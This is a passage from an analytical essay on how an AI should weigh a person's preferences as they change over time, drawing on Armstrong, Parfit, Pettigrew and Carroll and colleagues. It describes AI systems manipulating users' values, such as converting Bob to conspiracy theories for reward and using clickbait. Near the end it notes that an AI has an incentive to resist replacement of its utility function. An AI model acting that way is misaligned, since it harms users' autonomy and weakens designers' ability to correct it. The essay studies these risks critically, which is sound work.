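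It would also smooth out real changes of mind. About half the participants tended to rely on fewer considerations as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers represent them better if they were getting tired, but the later ones do if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to know people's reasons. Armstrong's procedure has an advantage here because it looks for the mental model behind each judgement.

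Armstrong describes the choice of period as a trade-off. A short period gives too much influence to momentary urges, and a long one allows more drift and manipulation. Suppose the weight of a preference is rising by 0.1 a day, and the person's mood typically moves each day's reading by 3, up or down. The AI averages its readings over the days up to t.

| Days averaged | Typical error from mood | Error from using old readings |
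|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 31 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 91 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

As the period gets longer, the error from mood falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days, while the error from old readings grows steadily. With these figures, the best period is about 12 days. If the preference were changing a tenth as fast, the best period would be nearly two months. No single period suits every preference, because some, such as appetite, change faster than others, such as religion.

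Averaging over equal periods before and after t would cancel a steady drift. But it would need readings from after t, when the AI may already have influenced the person.

Keeping the period short gives only limited protection against manipulation. Armstrong pointed out in *New circumstances, new values?* (2017) that we see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation but object to brainwashing, and that for a powerful enough AI the two might be the same. Existing systems have some influence of this kind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations shifted people's moral values in a chosen direction, and that the shift persisted. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the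 next time. Choosing a t before the AI's influence therefore matters more than keeping the period short.

### Forecasting someone's values

The 2018 scheme in *Resolving human values* extends much further into the future. The AI averages the predicted strength of each value over futures free of its undue influence, with each day's weight 0.999 times the previous day's. A value held about 693 days from now counts half as much as one held today. The coming year gets 31% of the total weight, so the average depends mostly on what the person will want after that.

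This can lead to different advice from a function tied to t. Suppose the bacon eater now gives slimness a weight of 40 and bacon a weight of 20. The AI predicts that the diet will become miserable, and that after 60 days the weight on slimness will fall to 10 and stay there. The first 60 days account for 5.8% of the average, so slimness gets

0.058 × 40 + 0.942 × 10 ≈ 11.7.

Bacon still gets 20, so the 2018 assistant favours bacon from the first day, while an assistant using U_H^t favours the diet. Similarly, if the AI expected a believer to lose their faith in exactly a year, it would cut the weight of their religious values to 31% of its present level while they were still devout.

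Even if the forecast is accurate, it may be a poor guide to how to help. A dieter who asks for support presumably knows that people often give up, and may have asked for that reason. The forecast also leaves out much of what the AI could do for them, so it may predict a failure that the AI could have helped prevent.

Looking ahead works better when people are wrong about what they want. Someone may want to be slim because they expect it to make them happy. The 2018 assistant would predict how they would react to becoming slim, and Armstrong would even let it consider impossible futures, such as one in which a miracle made them slim but no happier. If they turned out not to care about slimness for its own sake, the assistant would give happiness most of the weight. The 2019 version can reach the same conclusion from the person's mental model, in which slimness leads to happiness. The two versions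 disagree about changes that don't correct a mistake.

The later version can still use forecasts, but only as evidence. If an AI understands how people's preferences change, predicting what someone will say next month can help it estimate what they would have said today. For example, if Nina chooses an orange on Tuesday, that may show that she already liked variety on Monday.

### Present aims and future selves

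Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person's future desires give them reasons now. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) discusses the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves, and that we should care equally about all parts of our future. Its rival, the Present-aim Theory, holds that we have most reason to do whatever best achieves our present aims, which may concern other people or the distant future. U_H^t resembles the Present-aim Theory in that next year's preferences count only if the person cares about them today.

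Parfit argues that the Self-interest Theory is open to attack from two sides because it tells people to disregard when a benefit comes, but not who receives it. A moralist can ask why it should matter who receives a benefit if it doesn't matter when. A defender of present aims can ask why people may give special importance to themselves but not to what they want now. The argument helps Armstrong by showing that giving equal weight to one's whole life is not an obviously neutral starting point. However, as *Parfit's P* explains, Parfit favoured a "critical" version of the Present-aim Theory, on which some aims can be irrational in themselves, whereas U_H^t does not exclude such aims.

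The usual objection to present aims is that they can justify imprudence. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought it absurd that someone could have reason today to do what they know they will have reason to undo tomorrow. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* takes a middle position, arguing that we are sometimes justified in treating our future reasons as having authority now, partly because we often fail to recognise what we currently care about. An AI could accept this and still use a function that describes the person's preferences at time t, since a future concern may be the best available evidence of a present one.

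In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as something like a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. Each self has its own utility function, and he argues that the self who is deciding should use a weighted average of them. One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and with those values she would find police work frustrating because it leaves so little room for self-direction. But police officers tend to adopt the values of their workplace, and she expects that she would come to value conformity more and enjoy the job.

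Suppose that Aneri gives conservation a score of 7, now and later, and gives police work 4 now but 8 once she has joined. If her present self has a weight of p, police work gets

4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p.

This is more than 7 only if p is below 25%. With equal weights, conservation scores higher, 7 to 6. U_H^t sets p to 100% unless Aneri already wants her later satisfaction to count.

The calculation assumes that an 8 from Aneri the police officer means the same as an 8 from Aneri today. Nothing in either self's preferences guarantees this. Doubling all of one self's scores wouldn't change that self's decisions, but it can change the result of the calculation. If we double the police officer's 8 to 16, police work gets an average of 10 and beats conservation.

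Pettigrew devotes a chapter to ways of putting the scores on a common scale. One is the Zero-One Rule, which assigns 0 to every self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. This makes the scores comparable by stipulation, but it gives a self that cares passionately about its career the same range as one that hardly cares what happens.

Armstrong faces the same problem if he averages U_H^t over a period, though it is much less serious over a week. Most of a person's preferences barely change in that time, so the AI can measure the others against them. If Nina's dislike of toothache is the same on both days, the AI can give it the same score on both and measure her liking for fruit against it. Over 50 years fewer preferences stay the same, so the average depends more on an arbitrary choice of scale.

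How long a change lasts also affects how seriously we take it. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes somebody who at 1 p.m. wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants to stay for thirty once logged on, and at 1.31 again thinks five would have been better. Most of us side with the preferences before and after the temptation. We are less sure which preferences to side with when somebody prefers a child-free life but would come to prefer parenthood after adopting, because the new preference would last. An average over a day handles the temptation well but doesn't settle whether to adopt.

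### When an AI can change what people want

The selves Pettigrew describes change through work, parenthood and age. An AI that serves someone for years also changes them, and its reasons to use that influence depend on how it counts their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this formally. At each step the world is in some state and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so an action that the person scores highly now can get a low score from them after they change.

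In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would score the first exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing totals 0, so the AI converts him.

In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. With his AI assistant's encouragement, he could become one, but he would then dislike being a poet. An AI that follows his original ambition will keep pushing him to write poetry long after he has come to hate it.

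Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob, if he stays converted long enough |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost any influence that leaves them approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locking in their first values, or making Derek miserable |
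| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the AI | Some harmful influence, as with Derek, but no deliberate improvement on natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | No influence, even helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait |
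| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Whatever that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only plans that no version thinks worse than doing nothing |

Every objective either allows influence that seems wrong or rules out too much. The last one, which combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, is the safest, but in Bob's case it leaves doing nothing as the only option. Carroll and colleagues already assume that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change, so better forecasts would not solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide whose judgement counts.

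They also prove that, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them, real-time reward always makes influence worthwhile over a long enough period if the person would on average give higher scores afterwards. Looking only one step ahead does not reliably prevent harmful influence, because clickbait, for example, earns reward immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

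U_H^t is closest to initial reward, and the 2018 scheme is closest to natural shifts, though it combines the predicted values into one function instead of switching between them over time. The criticism of initial reward therefore seems to apply to Armstrong. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one set of preferences to another. U_H^t can, because it ranks whole histories, including the person's state at each point. If Derek wants to be a poet but would hate to be trapped in a life he had come to loathe, both wishes belong in the function, so the AI has a reason to stop pushing him. This protects people who have such a wish when the AI consults them, but not someone who is certain that they will never change.

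In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to relying on any single snapshot of preferences, since it may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. They would have an AI pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit restricts how much conflict the AI may create between the person's immediate wants and deeper values. Another requires that the person, looking back from the end of the period, not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

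This is less restrictive than ParetoUD, which they criticise because doing nothing always satisfies it. It also encourages manipulation less than final reward does, since an AI gains nothing from approval beyond the required level. But an AI could still meet the requirement by changing the person until they approved, so the other limits have to prevent that. Somebody also has to decide how much conflict and dissatisfaction is too much.

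Other recent work mostly assumes that an AI should keep up with changes in its user's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that assistants which aim at a person's current inferred preferences fail to account for later changes in the person or in society. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models notice such changes. In one of its cases, a simulated user who liked emotional support in the form of stories comes to prefer a step-by-step plan after various life events, and the model has to choose the plan. Always counting the latest preference as correct is sensible for conversational style, but it means the test cannot show whether a model would also go along with a change in preference that the model itself had caused.

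### Which changes should count?

An AI that follows some changes and not others needs a way to tell them apart. Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, distinguishes three things that can happen to a value:

- **Replacement.** Someone who used to eat meat comes to think that animals matter morally, and becomes a vegetarian.
- **Development.** Someone who values courage comes to value compassion as well.
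- **Refinement.** Someone who took honesty to mean never saying anything false comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

For Ammann, a genuine change is one that could have gone another way. She imagines a child who hates violence. The child might grow into a pacifist, or might conclude that only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Nothing about the child shows which view they will reach, though one could say that the adult's view was there all along. She also argues that such change is unavoidable, because nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world. People keep meeting situations they have never thought about, and have to form an attitude to them.

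This is a serious difficulty for a function fixed at an early date. U_H^t has to rank a world without armies against a world with a powerful peacekeeping state, even if H is a child who has never considered either. The procedure will produce some ranking by generalising from the child's feelings about playground fights. An AI that acted on that ranking for decades would settle the question before the child had grown up and formed a view on it.

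People can be glad afterwards of a change that violated their autonomy, so the natural test of whether they are glad of it can go badly wrong. Pettigrew describes a case, based on work by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, in which a government plainly violates someone's autonomy by using subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to persuade them to adopt a child. The new parent comes to love the child, and is grateful for the government's methods when they come to light.

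The test can also reject every option. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will think it a failure. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing what she would consider a good book. An AI that required her later approval could therefore neither help her write the novel nor advise her against it.

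Asking which preferences someone would prefer to have does not settle the matter either. Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others, so that the parent is also glad to be someone who values parenthood. We therefore have to specify when the higher-order preferences are held too. For U_H^t, that time is t, and a change counts as welcome if, before it happened, the person would have welcomed both the change and the way it came about. The government's campaign fails this standard, but so would many good changes that people resist at first, such as a bigot's gradual loss of prejudice.

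### Fixing values for good

Armstrong expects human preferences to stabilise soon. But he recognises that many people consider moral growth part of who they are, and that they might lose something important if an AI satisfied all their preferences but kept those preferences fixed for ever.

He thinks a fixed function can accommodate a lot of growth. People can become more skilled and knowledgeable, and some learning about facts looks very like moral learning. Someone who wants whatever political system makes humanity flourish may discover that anarchism does, and become an anarchist without changing their underlying values. If an AI gives weight to everybody's preferences, society's conduct may also improve without any individual changing their mind. People can also agree to change as part of a bargain. For example, someone might adopt more anarchist values if the Anarchist party moved towards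 theirs in return.

Growth that goes beyond this is harder to preserve. Armstrong considers programming people's values to become slowly less selfish, but says this feels like a cheat, because we would already know where we were going and would just be taking the long route. He also considers letting values change freely within certain limits. But if someone values music now and will value chess in ten years, resources used for their later chess are partly wasted by today's standards. An AI maximising U_H^t would therefore have a reason to prevent the change unless the function gave enough weight to growth itself. Armstrong compares valuing growth to valuing other things that people enjoy for how they come about, and for which they will accept a less efficient result.

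Some people do want to change in this way. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to be slightly less serious, and he knows that seeing more of his friend Gail would make him so. His U_H^t would favour seeing more of Gail, even though his other preferences count against the resulting frivolity. However, Giang already knows what he wants to become. A wish to grow in ways one cannot yet foresee is much harder to score, because the function has to assign a value to the process while the result is unknown.

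The strongest objection to U_H^t is that it might give a person's passing preferences permanent authority. Decision theorists have a similar worry about resolute choice, in which someone picks the plan that looks best now and then follows it exactly. Pettigrew objects that a resolute person with a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. An AI that spent 60 years maximising a 20-year-old's U_H^t would impose such a plan from outside.

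Armstrong's definition does not require this, because it defines U_H^t without specifying how long to use it. Designers could calculate a new function every year, but that brings back the problem of influence. An AI that cares only about this year's function has a reason to resist the replacement, while one that will be judged by next year's function has a reason to make the person easier to satisfy by then. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining may not undo a lock-in, because someone the AI has already changed may ask to stay as they are. For example, if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his new function will give high utility to seeing more conspiracy theories.

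Historical evidence might help show what good change looks like. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes ProgressGym, a 2024 project that treats alignment as moral progress over time and studies how historical moral data could guide future decisions. But for an AI to learn from history this way, someone has to judge which changes were progress, and people from different periods would disagree about that.

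The function's dependence on time matters more the longer an AI uses the function and the more power the AI has. An assistant that uses last month's U_H^t to shop for someone can do little harm, and the person can correct it. An AI that shaped a whole life, or a society, would need a function that specified in advance which later selves may overrule it. Few people have considered that question, so the designers' defaults would determine most of the answer.
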